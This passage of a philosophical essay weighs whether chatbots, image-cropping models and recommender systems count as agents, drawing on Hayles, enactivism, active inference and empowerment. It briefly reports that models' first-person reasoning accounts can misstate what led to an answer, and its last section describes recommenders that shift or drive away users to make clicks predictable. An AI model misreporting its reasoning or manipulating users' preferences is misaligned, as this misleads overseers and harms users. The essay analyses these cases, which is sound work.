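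The lack of an unfamiliar story matters most, because a great deal of criticism of this one is available online. Hayles herself cites Horace He's finding that GPT-4 solved all ten problems from a coding test posted before 2021 but none of ten posted later, which suggests that it had been reproducing answers from its training data. The essay on the self may have been original, but we cannot tell from the sessions. They do show that ChatGPT could produce organised and relevant criticism on request, which is more than the word "parrot" suggests.

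### Applying the five criteria

It is odd to say that a model senses its conceptual environment, because on Hayles's description the model constructs that environment during training. By the time anyone asks about James, the environment is part of the model, as a taxi driver's knowledge of London is part of the driver. Only the text in the context window reaches the model from outside. Receiving that text would meet Hayles's criterion of sensing, but a spam filter would meet it too.

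The muddled plot summary shows that ChatGPT can be wrong, but this is poor evidence of interpretation, because a fixed response can be wrong too. A better test would be to give the model the same sentence in different contexts and check whether its reading changes to suit each one. "She left him the carpet" means one thing in a will and another in a story about burglars. Language models handle many cases like this, so they probably meet the criterion, though Hayles's sessions do little to show it.

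Flexibility requires variation that depends on the circumstances, so a die is not flexible even though its results vary. When ChatGPT gives two different answers to the same prompt, the differences come largely from random sampling and would mostly disappear if the temperature were set to zero. The model would still answer a question about salt differently for a cook than for a chemist, and that variation does depend on the circumstances. The same distinction applies to *E. coli*, because the timing of its tumbles helps it find food, while the random direction it takes afterwards does not.

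Hayles bases her case for anticipation on the model's ability to predict what people will think and do. Her examples of anticipation in organisms involve more than prediction, because the organisms also prepare for what they expect. The Cornish mallow turns its leaves towards the coming sunrise, whereas a chatbot that says where someone will look for her glasses has only answered a question. The planned rhyme is a closer match, since the model prepared a line for a word it had not yet produced. Hayles also says that language models realise that people are modelling them, but her sessions don't test this.

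Training fits Hayles's definition of learning well. Barandiaran and Almendros explain that a model might at first rate "purple" the most probable word after "Elephants don't play", and after many small adjustments rate "chess" the most probable instead. These adjustments all change the same network, unlike the evolution that stopped *E. coli* from preparing for maltose.

The chatbot that Hayles talked to had learned, but it was no longer learning in this way. That does not seem to disqualify it, since someone who can no longer form new memories has still learned to read. But it makes the comparison with *Mimosa* weaker than it looks, because a plant that stops folding its leaves is adjusting to what is happening to it now.

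Something like learning happens within a conversation. If Hayles had told ChatGPT that Vereker was the novelist, its next summary would probably have been right. Engineers use the term few-shot learning for a model picking up a task from a few examples in its prompt. But only the text changes, and the model's internal numbers stay the same. The slime mould in the trap was similar, because the slime trail it relied on to avoid old ground was on the agar and not in its body. Whether a chatbot learns from a correction depends on whether the conversation counts as part of the chatbot, and SIRAL doesn't settle that.

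### Memory and selves

The best-known chatbots now keep information between sessions, although Hayles says that a language model forgets everything when a session ends. OpenAI began adding a memory feature to ChatGPT in 2024, and in 2025 extended it to draw on past conversations more generally. The software stores text about the user and her earlier sessions, and puts some of it into the context window of a new one. Someone who once mentioned a nut allergy may therefore get nut-free recipes weeks later. The underlying model's internal numbers stay the same, so Hayles is still right about the model, but by her own definition of learning, the product built around it now learns from one conversation to the next.

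She cares about memory because she links it to selfhood. She recalls Oliver Sacks's patient Jimmie G., who could not form new memories, which led Sacks to wonder whether Jimmie still had a soul. She thinks language models have no desires or emotions, and no selves in the human sense. She grants them a kind of awareness, but it differs so much from human experience that she prefers not to call it consciousness. She suggests that adding long-term memory might lead towards a self. Stored notes supply that memory, but her list of what is missing also includes emotions, physical experience and a social life.

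ChatGPT agreed with her, saying that it had no consciousness, beliefs, values or personal intentions. In 2022, Google's model LaMDA had told Blake Lemoine, an employee of the company, that it felt joy and feared being switched off. Hayles treats LaMDA's statements with caution because they could simply echo human writing. The same caution should apply to ChatGPT's denials, which could come from its training texts or from its developers' efforts to shape how it describes itself. A denial is no better evidence than a claim if the system would produce either one whatever its actual condition. Hayles does consider that ChatGPT may be giving stock answers when it lists its limitations as a critic, but elsewhere she takes its remarks about human life as a sign that it realises it is not human.

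Hayles's claim that ChatGPT has no desires also limits what her argument can show about agency. If she is right, then on the causal theory ChatGPT could meet all five of her criteria and still never act for a reason, just as the translation program interprets words but never does anything.

### The enactive verdict

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three enactive conditions and reach a more negative conclusion. They find that language models fail the conditions of individuality and normativity, and partly fail the condition of interactional asymmetry.

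The model lacks individuality because people supply everything that keeps it in existence. It is hard even to say whether the system is the trained network or the hardware. The network is a set of operations that transform its input, and a conversation does not change it. The hardware stays the same whether it is running a chatbot or nothing. Neither produces or maintains itself.

Since the enactive definition allows habits to sustain one another, one could look for individuality in the conversation instead. A chatbot that has started telling a story in a pirate's voice will tend to keep using it, because its earlier sentences are now part of its input. This is a little like a smoking habit, in which each cigarette changes the smoker and makes the next cigarette more likely. However, the chatbot's sentences change only the text, and the pattern does nothing to keep itself going once the user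 stops typing.

On normativity, Barandiaran and Almendros argue that nothing is at stake for a language model. A bacterium that swims into poison may die, but a chatbot that gives a wrong answer is no worse off. As evidence that the model has no norms of its own, they point out that it often repeats itself unproductively and recognises a mistake only when someone asks it to check. This evidence is weaker now that, as they report, developers often build self-checking into "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. A model that catches its own arithmetic slip halfway through has recognised a mistake without anyone pointing it out. They could still object that the developers set the standard and that the model does not care about meeting it. This objection is more important, and it does not depend on how many mistakes models catch.

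It is less clear whether the model lacks interactional asymmetry. Barandiaran and Almendros picture it as rolling down a fixed slope from the prompt to the reply, with some chance in its route. But each token it adds changes its next input, so it can partly reshape the slope as it goes. They accept that this makes it more of a source of its own behaviour, especially when developers add tools and memory. They still hold that it does not act, because it lacks individuality and norms.

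Some philosophers define the mind by how a system represents the world and draws inferences from what it represents. Someone who reads that it will rain, knows what umbrellas are for and takes one has drawn an inference of this kind. A language model can make the same inference. It cannot pick up an umbrella, but it can tell somebody else to, and on this view the means of carrying out the conclusion doesn't matter. Barandiaran and Almendros grant that language models can comfortably count as agents on this view. They reject the view, including the idea that getting from input to output by sensible inference is enough for agency.

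### Whether training supplies a norm

Training might seem to provide the norm that Barandiaran and Almendros say is missing. It adjusts the model until it mostly meets a standard, which is to predict the next token well, and the result becomes part of the model, stored in its weights. When the model continues "Elephants don't play" with "purple", it fails by the same standard that shaped it in training.

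Barandiaran and Almendros reply that the standard is "completely extrinsic" to the system's operations. Nothing measures the prediction error while a chatbot talks to a user, and the model would be unaffected if something did. One can take their point further, because engineers could train the same network to predict as badly as possible, and it would run just as smoothly and last just as long. But a cell whose norms were reversed so that starvation counted as success would soon die.

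The reply works if norms must come from self-maintenance, but it is much less convincing on the evolutionary view of norms. Natural selection does not operate inside the frog when it snaps at a pellet, yet on that view the frog still makes a mistake. Training explains a chatbot's responses much as selection explains the frog's. When ChatGPT gave the narrator Vereker's name, it departed from the published summaries that had shaped its answers, so it made a mistake in roughly the same sense as the frog.

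It is harder to say which norm training supplies. Training rewards likely text and, later, answers that people rate highly, but neither guarantees truth. An invented reference that looks plausible and pleases the user might meet both standards, although most people would call it a failure. The frog raises a similar puzzle, because selection favoured both snapping at dark spots and catching flies. Still, anyone who thinks a history of selection can give a frog norms needs a special reason to deny that a history of training can do the same for a chatbot. Barandiaran and Almendros can deny this only because they reject history as the source of norms in both cases.

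### Libraries and other cultural technologies

Even if a chatbot is not an agent, it is unlike most tools. Barandiaran and Almendros call it a "library-that-talks". It is trained on texts that people wrote for a purpose, such as recipes to help others cook and complaints to get their money back. Its output has the same kind of structure as these texts, and further training keeps that output within the bounds of what people find useful. So it can carry out a task such as summarising an article without having any purpose in doing so.

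People sometimes rehearse conversations with an absent friend and fill in the friend's side themselves. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that with a chatbot, the words come from outside the user, but the user still imagines a partner who is not there. This could explain why conversations with chatbots feel genuine, and why that feeling is poor evidence of agency. But the user's filling in does not show that nobody is there, because people also fill in a good deal when they talk to one another.

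Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans take a similar position in a 2025 article in *Science*, arguing that language models should be seen as cultural and social technologies rather than intelligent, autonomous agents. Farrell explains the idea in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* The idea draws partly on earlier work by Gopnik, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, who compared language models to writing, print and libraries. All of these pass on what people have found out. Children explore the world and discover new causes and effects, whereas a language model works on the text that such exploration has produced.

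The social part of the idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who studied how markets and bureaucracies process more information than any one person could. They do this by simplifying. A price, for instance, sums up many facts about supply and demand while leaving out nearly all the detail. Farrell and Shalizi think language models do something similar with the formulas and stereotypes of human culture.

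This account includes the testable claim that systems without direct feedback from the world are poor at discovering new causal relationships. Whether this is true may change as developers connect models to instruments and tools. Classifying a chatbot as a cultural or social technology does not settle whether it is an agent. A printed book is a cultural technology and does not act. A bureaucracy is a social technology made up of people who act, and some philosophers would say that the bureaucracy acts too. Comparing a chatbot to a library suggests that it is more like the book, but someone who thinks that chatbots act would reject the comparison.

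### Agency without intelligence

Luciano Floridi describes language models as agency without intelligence because he thinks they have separated the ability to act successfully from the need to understand anything. Barandiaran and Almendros take the opposite view, that a chatbot makes the collective intelligence of its human authors available but has no agency.

The disagreement is partly about how much the word "agent" covers. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Maud van Lier returns to a definition by Floridi and J. W. Sanders, in which an agent is a system in an environment that initiates a change, produces an effect or exerts power on it. Floridi and Sanders accepted that a person does not differ from an earthquake in this respect. Van Lier objects that "agent" then means little more than "cause", and that all the interesting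 distinctions have to come from adjectives added to it. She prefers a narrower sense, in which something is an agent only if things can be "up to" it. This excludes earthquakes but leaves open what would make a chatbot's next sentence up to the chatbot.

She also doubts that the success Floridi describes is achieved without intelligence. ChatGPT produces nothing without a prompt, and it usually needs a user who knows what to ask for and can judge the result. Van Lier therefore argues that if anything acts here, it is the person and the model together, and the person is intelligent. This describes someone drafting a letter with a chatbot well, but it applies less well when one program writes the prompt, another uses the reply, and nobody reads either.

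### A person and a chatbot as one cognitive process

Hayles would welcome the idea that people and chatbots work together. She calls such combinations cognitive assemblages, and in her view cognition is spread across all their cognitive members, human and technical. The poet John Cayley, who writes literary works that run as computer programs, rejects this view. Following the theorist Aden Evens, he holds that digital operations cannot join human thought in a single cognitive process.

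Cayley starts from the premise that a computer works only with formal symbols, which its program changes according to rules. On Evens's view, these symbols connect to the human world only through things that people have designed to look familiar. A document icon resembles a sheet of paper, but nothing in the computer's memory does. Cayley thinks words on a screen are like the icon. They look like language and become meaningful when somebody reads them, but no meaning passes back and forth while the program is running. A language model does not even work with words, since many of its tokens are only pieces of them. Cayley concludes that a writer and a program depend on each other without thinking together.

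Cayley is right that the reader does a great deal, as his own program shows. It prints 256 words picked at random from its own code, and any philosophical thoughts it prompts are entirely his. A chatbot is a harder case because it responds to what the user has just said and the user responds in turn, so each continually affects the other. Cayley can accept this and still deny that they share thinking, because he requires both sides to work with the same kind of representation.

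It is not obvious why they should have to. Barandiaran and Almendros discuss the idea that a potter thinks partly through the clay, which guides her hands as she shapes it, even though clay represents nothing. They believe language models can become more closely involved in a person's thinking than any earlier tool. When a program completes a writer's sentence in her own style, she may accept the words as what she meant, even though she did not write them. They call this "midtended" agency, because the intention takes shape between the person and the program. They deny that the chatbot is an agent, as Cayley presumably would, but think it can become part of what an agent does.

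### Full mental states

In 2025, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defended the much stronger view that systems such as ChatGPT have the whole range of cognitive states, including understanding, beliefs, desires and intentions. They leave consciousness out of the argument.

They start from the easily observed fact that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, rather than from a theory of mind or the details of the transformer. Answering a question normally involves knowing something, and knowing it involves believing it. Making a suggestion normally involves having an aim. Since these states come as a connected set, evidence for some is evidence for the rest. Mistakes do not defeat the argument, because people make them too. If a student mixed up Vereker and the narrator, she would have misremembered the story, but nobody would conclude that she had no beliefs about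 it.

Cappelen and Dever also reject the objection that a chatbot is "just" predicting the next word. Barandiaran and Almendros agree at least that a description of a system's smallest steps does not determine what the whole system can do. One could equally describe a person's brain as a mass of simple chemical events. Scale also makes intuitions about such cases unreliable. Barandiaran and Almendros estimate that someone working out by hand how GPT-3 summarises a short essay, at ten seconds per calculation, would need about 500 million years of working weeks.

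The starting observation is the weak point, because saying that ChatGPT "answers" a question already describes its output as something an agent does. Wong made the same complaint about agency benchmarks. A talking clock tells people the time when they press a button, but it has no beliefs about the time. Cappelen and Dever can reply that the ordinary description fits ChatGPT because, unlike the clock, it responds sensibly to an enormous range of questions and follow-ups. They treat behaviour as evidence of mental states, not as their definition, so Ned Block's machine with its stored conversations is not a direct counterexample. But Block's example shows that such evidence can mislead, and someone who knows how the machine works will give its conversation much less weight.

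Their view makes it difficult to interpret Hayles's sessions, in which ChatGPT told her that it had no beliefs. If ChatGPT was sincere, it believed what it said, so its claim was false. If it was not sincere, then at least some of its fluent answers do not express beliefs, and someone has to explain how to tell which ones do.

### What evidence could settle

Some of these disputes would yield to better experiments. Others would remain even if everyone agreed on how chatbots work and what they do.

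| Question | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does a chatbot interpret a story or repeat published criticism? | Asking about stories that appeared after its training |
| Does it notice its own mistakes? | Planting errors in its earlier replies and continuing without comment |
| Can it discover new causes and effects? | Comparing it with children on devices that neither has met before |
| Does a conversation count as part of the chatbot's memory? | Deciding where the system ends |
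| Can training give it norms of its own? | Deciding whether norms come from self-maintenance or from history |
| Can a person and a chatbot share one cognitive process? | Deciding whether the parts of such a process must be alike |

Hayles disagrees with Bender and colleagues partly about facts, because she thinks the networks of correlation do more than predict likely words. She disagrees with Barandiaran and Almendros mostly about criteria. Both sides say that chatbots can engage in real conversations but do not maintain themselves and have no desires. Hayles asks whether chatbots process information in the way that cognition requires, while Barandiaran and Almendros ask whether they act on their own account. A chatbot could therefore meet her criterion and fail theirs without either side being wrong about it.

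The two kinds of dispute are hard to separate in the disagreement between Cappelen and Dever, who think that a chatbot has desires, and Hayles, who thinks that it has none. Neither side points to an internal state that the other has overlooked, although they sound as if they disagree about what is inside the machine. Before they could settle the question, they would have to agree on what would count as a desire in a chatbot, for instance whether it would have to persist when the user changed the subject.

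## A model that crops and enlarges its own images

Some models can obtain a new observation by cropping, rotating or enlarging an image while they work on a question about it. Unlike a chatbot that asks a question, they don't depend on a person to answer. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) presented this ability in o3 and o4-mini, which the company released that April. OpenAI's earlier models processed an image only once, at the start, and had to answer from that.

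OpenAI has since withdrawn o3 from ChatGPT, but newer models work in a similar way. *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (Doshi, 2026) describes Google's version as a loop. The model plans what to inspect and writes a short program that changes the picture. The software adds the changed picture to the context window, and the model can then answer or take another look.

### What the extra looks add

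OpenAI's approach scored 95.7% on V*, a test of finding small details in large photographs. OpenAI compared its new models with older ones that also differed in other ways, so we can't tell how much looking at the image again raised the score. Doshi reports that letting Gemini 3 Flash run programs improves its results by 5–10% on most vision tests.

Anthropic published more detailed comparisons in September 2026. It tested three of its models with only the pictures or documents, and again with a cropping tool and a small computer for running programs.

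| Model | Chartography | BenchCAD | GDP.pdf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% → 86.2% | 0.437 → 0.843 | 85.4% → 85.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6% → 84.2% | 0.376 → 0.675 | 82.7% → 87.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% → 83.0% | 0.366 → 0.821 | 83.4% → 85.5% |

Chartography tests how well a model takes readings from unusual charts, such as wind roses and survival curves. In BenchCAD, the model must write a program that reproduces a machine part, and the score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the program's shape overlaps with the original. GDP.pdf consists of questions about professional documents, such as dosage tables and quarterly accounts.

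The tools roughly doubled Fable 5.1's scores on the charts and the machine parts but did not help it with the documents. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cropping, because a model with a computer can also measure a bar on a chart by counting pixels, or draw the part that its program describes and compare it with the original. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims further improvements in vision for the model's successor.

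### One photograph, step by step

One example in OpenAI's *Thinking with images* starts with a photograph of a notebook and the question "What is written on the notebook?" In about 20 seconds, o3 loads the photograph, finds that the writing is upside down, rotates the picture and crops it to the lower part.

The user chose the photograph and the question, and with them the goal. She said nothing about rotating or cropping.

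The developers chose which actions were possible. *VLA-Thinker* (2026), which describes a model for controlling robots, includes the instructions its model receives. In them, the developers describe a function called "crop_image", which takes the coordinates of a box and the number of the picture to crop, and tell the model to work out whether using it would help. The model can therefore enlarge part of an earlier enlargement, but it cannot rotate an image unless the developers supply a function for that.

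Training produced the general tendency to use such tools. According to *S1-VL* (2026), V-Thinker's developers trained it on prepared examples of cropping and annotation, whereas DeepEyes learned to manipulate images through reinforcement learning alone. Differences in training affect what a user has to ask for. Doshi says that Google trained Gemini 3 Flash to zoom in on fine details unprompted, but that in January 2026 it still needed a hint before it would rotate a picture. Someone who gave it the picture of the upside-down notebook might therefore have had to suggest rotating it.

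The rest depended on how o3 processed this particular photograph. Neither the question nor the training specified that the page was upside down or which part of it to enlarge. If the notebook had been the right way up, o3 would presumably not have rotated the image. This is selection in the same sense as for the slime mould, whose response to slime depended on what else was available. Chance also plays a part. OpenAI says its models may reason differently on different attempts at the same problem, and that some attempts end in a wrong answer.

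### Whether the model uses what it sees

OpenAI's account of the notebook is in the first person, as if o3 were explaining its reasons, but such accounts can misrepresent what led to an answer. Similarly, a model can use a visual tool without relying much on the image it returns. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) reports that when researchers train a model to use these tools, most of the improvement comes from the model's own ability, not from the returned images. *ViRA* (2026) likewise says that audits often find that the returned crops matter little.

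If the model would have given the same answer after cropping the wrong part of the picture, the crop did not guide the answer. Wayne Wu holds that attention selects the input that guides a response, so on his account the model would not have attended to what it enlarged.

The Chartography scores are compatible with the audits because the two measure different things. The audits concern where the benefit of *training* a model to use tools comes from, while Anthropic took the tools away from a model already trained to use them. Cropping may also matter a great deal for a dense chart and hardly at all for a photograph whose details are visible at first glance.

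The training reward is part of the problem. If a model is rewarded only for its final answer, a right answer gets the same reward whether the crop before it was useful or pointless. *S1-VL* warns that models may then learn a spurious association between using tools and reasoning well. According to *ViRA*, some recent methods reward a crop only if it covers the relevant evidence or helps more than a random crop or no crop.

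A model can even learn to do without the crop. *Thinking Without Images* (2026) trains a model to pick a region of the original picture, describe what a closer look would show, and reason from that description. It reports strong results on questions about fine detail, with much less computation. The original view must have contained enough detail to answer those questions, so a crop would mainly have made the information easier to use.

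### Eye movements and Tetris

In 1988 the computer scientist Ruzena Bajcsy argued that machine perception should be active, meaning that a system should control its sensors according to what it has found so far and what its task requires. Dou, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Large*, give the usual reason, which is that a changing environment offers more information than a system with limited resources can process, so the system has to select what to sense. Their example is Guardian, a program from the early 1990s that monitored hospital patients and adjusted which data it inspected as a patient's condition or its own workload changed.

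Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues trained a neural network to make such choices in 2014. The network saw only a small patch of a picture at a time, sharp in the middle and coarser towards the edges. After each glimpse, it chose where to look next. It received a reward for classifying the picture correctly, but nobody told it where to look. DeepEyes learned to zoom by the same general method. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) calls the result an "observation policy", a rule for choosing the next observation based on earlier ones.

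People also see fine detail only in the middle of their field of view, and they move their eyes about three times a second. The psychologist Alfred Yarbus showed in the 1960s that these movements depend on the viewer's task. He recorded people's eye movements as they looked at a painting of a man arriving unexpectedly in a family's living room. Viewers looked mostly at the faces when he asked how old the people in it were, and more at the furniture and clothes when he asked how wealthy the family was.

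Enlarging part of a photograph does something similar, because it can recover details lost in the overall view. But a crop can only show what the camera recorded, so zooming in on a photograph of a breakfast table can't reveal what is behind the milk jug, which someone at the table could see by leaning over.

Rotating the notebook helps in a different way because it adds no detail. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio found the same behaviour in people playing Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling pieces together. They reported in 1994 that players often rotate a piece more than is needed to place it. Turning a piece on the screen takes about a third of a second, including the time to choose the button, whereas imagining the same turn takes about a second. Players also push a piece against the side wall and back to check which column it is in.

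Kirsh and Maglio called these epistemic actions. A pragmatic action brings someone physically closer to a goal, while an epistemic action makes a problem easier to think about. Shuffling Scrabble tiles is another example, because it scores no points but helps the player see words. Similarly, Anthropic reports that having its models manipulate and crop an image can be much more cost-effective than only having them think for longer.

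The only use of rotating a picture of a notebook is to make the writing easier to read, so it is a better candidate for an action taken to get an observation than the swimming of *E. coli*, which also takes the cell to its food.

The rotation could still be a habit that training has reinforced, which the model carries out whether or not it needs to. OpenAI lists redundant image manipulations as a limitation of its models. To tell a habit from a choice, it would help to know whether a model prefers the more informative of two looks, which requires a way to measure how informative a look will be.

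### Expected free energy

Active inference provides such a measure. It is a theory from neuroscience, associated above all with Karl Friston, on which an agent has beliefs about the state of the world and preferences about what it will observe. It scores each possible action by its expected free energy, G, and chooses the action with the lowest score. Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, use this version:

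G(a) = E[−log p\*(o)] − E[KL(q(x | o, a) ‖ q(x))]

Here *a* is an action, *o* is what the agent might observe after taking it, and *x* is whatever the agent is uncertain about. E is the average over the observations the agent expects if it takes *a*.

The first term is the risk. The function p\*(o) is high for observations the agent prefers and low for those it wants to avoid, so the risk is high when the agent expects unwelcome observations. The second term is the expected gain in information. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the agent's belief after the observation, q(x | o, a), would be from its present belief, q(x). The formula subtracts this term, so an action that would give the agent more information gets a lower score.

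The cook who opens the oven door learns whether her cake has risen, but the cold air may make it sink. The information she would gain lowers G and the risk to the cake raises it, so whether she should look depends on which effect is larger.

A fuller version of the formula adds an ambiguity penalty for unreliable observations, such as reading a sign through a steamed-up window. The penalty is zero if each possible answer would completely determine the observation.

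When the agent has no preference between the possible observations, the risk is the same for every action, and the best action is simply the most informative one. Suppose someone photographs a railway station and asks which of four platforms her train leaves from. The model considers all four equally likely, so its uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. It could enlarge either of two details:

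- **A sign** shows whether the train leaves from platforms 1 and 2 or from platforms 3 and 4. Either way, two platforms remain, which is log₂ 2 = 1 bit of uncertainty. The gain is 2 − 1 = 1 bit.
- **The board at platform 3** shows only whether the train leaves from there. There is a 1/4 chance that it does, which leaves no uncertainty, and a 3/4 chance that it doesn't, which leaves three platforms, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits, so the gain is about 0.81 bits.

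The model should therefore enlarge the sign, even though only enlarging the board could settle the question in one look. If a second sign separates the remaining pair, the model needs exactly two crops, while checking the boards one by one would take 2.25 on average.

Looking also takes time and money. Dutta and colleagues show that an observation is worth making only if its expected information exceeds its cost, measured in the same units. If each crop cost the equivalent of 0.9 bits, the sign would be worth enlarging but the board would not.

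### Choosing questions in a text game

Dutta and colleagues tested how well seven language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose what to find out. The models played a version of Twenty Questions that used text tables instead of pictures, and they had no tools. Each table listed 25 to 300 items with their attributes, and the model had to identify a hidden item by asking about one attribute at a time. In a sample game with 25 places, the model asked whether the hidden place was on the coast. The answer was no, which left nine places and reduced the uncertainty from 4.64 bits to 3.17.

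The rules were simple enough that Dutta and colleagues could calculate the best possible strategy. They worked backwards from the end of the game, because the most informative next question is not always part of the best sequence. The models made steady progress but asked more questions than the best strategy required. This suggests that their choice of questions depends, though imperfectly, on how informative the answers would be. People playing Twenty Questions also waste questions, so falling short of the best strategy is hardly evidence against agency.

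A second experiment tested incomplete requests. A user asked for a product description without specifying its tone, length or format. A model that asked no questions met the requirements in one in 24 tasks (about 4%). That rose to nine in 24 (37.5%) when a rule chose up to two questions to ask, weighing how much each would reveal against the burden of asking it. The rule was separate from the language model, and simulated users answered truthfully, so the experiment shows that asking the right questions helps, but not that a language model can choose them.

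Dutta and colleagues propose active inference as a way to design the part of an AI system that decides whether to look further or act. They mention inspecting an image as a possible use but did not test it. They also say active inference and reinforcement learning are not sharply different, because a reward can include a bonus for information.

A model that learned to crop from rewards might therefore choose much as the formula recommends without calculating G. Those who use active inference as a criterion of agency have to say whether choosing this way is enough. If it is, the criterion comes close to Dennett's intentional stance, since it requires only that we can predict what the system does by attributing beliefs and preferences to it. If the system must contain those beliefs and preferences and use them to choose, good cropping alone does not show that it is an agent.

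### Measuring agency in a maze

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) take the stricter view in *Active Inference*. Drawing on Davidson, they require an agent's actions to come from its own beliefs and desires, to follow rationally from its understanding of the world, and to be explainable to an observer in those terms. An active inference program meets these requirements by design, because its beliefs and preferences are explicit parts of the program that anyone can inspect.

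They illustrate the idea with a simulated T-shaped maze. One arm contains cheese and the other an electric shock, and a cue at the bottom shows which arm has the cheese. An agent that enters either arm has to stay there. Going to the cue first plays the same role as turning the notebook round before reading it.

To measure agency, Wilson and colleagues calculate the agent's empowerment, which is the maximum information that its choice of action could carry about what it observes next:

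Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; O)

A is the action, O the next observation, and I the information they share. The maximum is over all possible ways of choosing between the actions, p(a). In the simplest case, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of clearly different results the agent can bring about.

At the start, the agent can go left, right or to the cue. Left and right each offer an even chance of cheese or a shock, so as far as the agent can tell, they amount to one option. With the cue, that makes two options, and its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Once it is in an arm, its actions make no difference, and its empowerment is 0. If it goes to the cue, it learns what each arm contains and has three distinct options, so its empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. Wilson and colleagues call these three levels intermediate, low and high agency.

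The calculation shows that an exploratory move can increase an agent's control in this maze. Empowerment is less convincing as a measure of agency. A prisoner locked in a cell has few options but is no less an agent than he was before, so empowerment seems to measure his situation rather than his agency. The score also doesn't depend on how the agent chooses. A program with accurate beliefs would score the same whether it picked its next move carefully or by rolling a die.

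Wilson and colleagues acknowledge another difficulty. In a standard software version of the maze, the observations are more finely divided, and empowerment is at its maximum from the first step. The result therefore depends partly on how the modeller describes the maze.

They set the agent's beliefs by hand and did not measure any language model. To apply their criteria to o3, someone would first have to find states inside it that work as beliefs and preferences. They also propose that as a system's empowerment increases, the people who govern it should rely less on external restrictions and more on shaping its preferences. The maze has neither kind of control, so it doesn't test this proposal.

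### The argument that generative AI is passive

Some defenders of active inference think present AI systems lack something more basic, because they don't learn by acting. In 2024 the cognitive scientist Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues, including Friston, argued that generative AI learns passively and that this limits its understanding. Animals, in their view, learn what things mean by acting on them. A toddler who pushes a cup of milk discovers that it tips over, and each push tests what she expected to happen. A model trained on text and pictures can learn that cups, tipping and spilt milk go together, but it learns this from data that people collected, without pushing any cups itself. Pezzulo and colleagues add that animals learn in the course of keeping themselves alive.

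An experiment on kittens gives some support to the first part of this argument. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for sessions in a carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements pulled the other round in a small carriage, so both saw much the same things. The kittens that had walked learned to guide their movements by sight, while those in the carriage did not avoid a steep drop or put out their paws as a surface approached. The kittens learned less from much the same visual input when their own movements didn't control it. But the experiment tested visually guided movement, which is very different from knowing what words mean, and people learn what a glacier is without touching one.

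Models that crop images are a partial counterexample to the argument. DeepEyes learned by trying out crops and either getting a reward or not, so its training included the consequences of its own actions, and it is not quite accurate to call such a model passive.

The model learned only a limited amount from these actions, however. Enlarging a picture of a cup shows more detail but not what would happen if somebody pushed the cup. Pezzulo and colleagues could also point out that such a model has already learned a great deal about cups from data that other people collected, and that its developers add the cropping afterwards. The audits support this objection, since most of the benefit of the added training seems not to come from the crops.

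BenchCAD is a better answer to the argument. The model writes a program for a machine part, draws the result, compares it with the target and revises the program to correct any differences. The comparison tests the program much as the toddler's pushes test her expectations. A robot that used a crop to decide where to put its gripper would go further, because its next movement would change the scene.

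Like the chatbot, these models still have nothing at stake. Pezzulo and colleagues treat acting on the world and staying alive as closely connected, as they are in animals, but a machine could act without having to stay alive. If understanding requires a system to test its expectations by acting, then better tools and robots could supply what these models lack. If it also requires that the results matter to the system, a robot that pushed cups would be no closer to understanding them than o3 is.

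## A recommender system that changes its users

A recommender system chooses the few items from a large collection that a person will see, such as the next video on YouTube or the posts at the top of a social media feed. It learns what to show her from what she clicks on. Showing her a video can change what she wants to watch next, so the system can change the person it later learns from.

### How a recommender learns from clicks

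Many recommenders work in stages. A quick procedure cuts millions of items down to a few hundred, and a slower one predicts how likely the user is to click on, like, share or finish each one. The software shows her the highest-scoring items and records what she does. Engineers regularly retrain the system on these records, so today's clicks affect next week's recommendations.

When the recommender filters a person's inputs, it also filters its own, because it gets data on whether she clicks on an item only if it shows her that item. Showing a vegetarian recipe to someone who has only seen recipes with meat gives the system a new observation, much as a cook gets one by opening the oven door.

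Clicks are an imperfect guide to tastes. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about politics at their university. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because he saw his friends in the photographs. The system has the same record for both, but Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article about national politics.

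*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms that change the inputs they later receive. For example, a recipe site that shows mostly steak may make some users like steak more and drive vegetarians away. Both changes can make the remaining users' clicks easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues don't think such shifts are always bad. A good collision alarm also changes its own inputs, because drivers brake and the crashes it predicted don't happen.

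### The next click and later clicks

Suppose a cooking site makes two recommendations to the same person, one after the other. For the first, it can choose between two videos.

- **Item A** is a pasta recipe like those she already watches. She clicks on it with probability 0.6. It leaves her tastes unchanged, so she also clicks on the next recommendation with probability 0.6.
- **Item B** is an introduction to baking bread. She clicks on it with probability 0.5, but seeing it gets her interested in baking, which raises the probability of the next click from 0.6 to 0.9.

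A system that maximises the next click picks A, because A has 0.6 expected clicks and B has 0.5. A system that maximises clicks over both recommendations picks B, because B leads to 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 expected clicks and A to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2.

Engineers can produce the long-run system by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour according to numerical rewards. Large platforms, including Facebook, have begun to use it for recommendations. Here the program could receive a reward of 1 for a click and 0 for no click. Because B yields less reward than A at first, the program needs some way to credit B with the later click.

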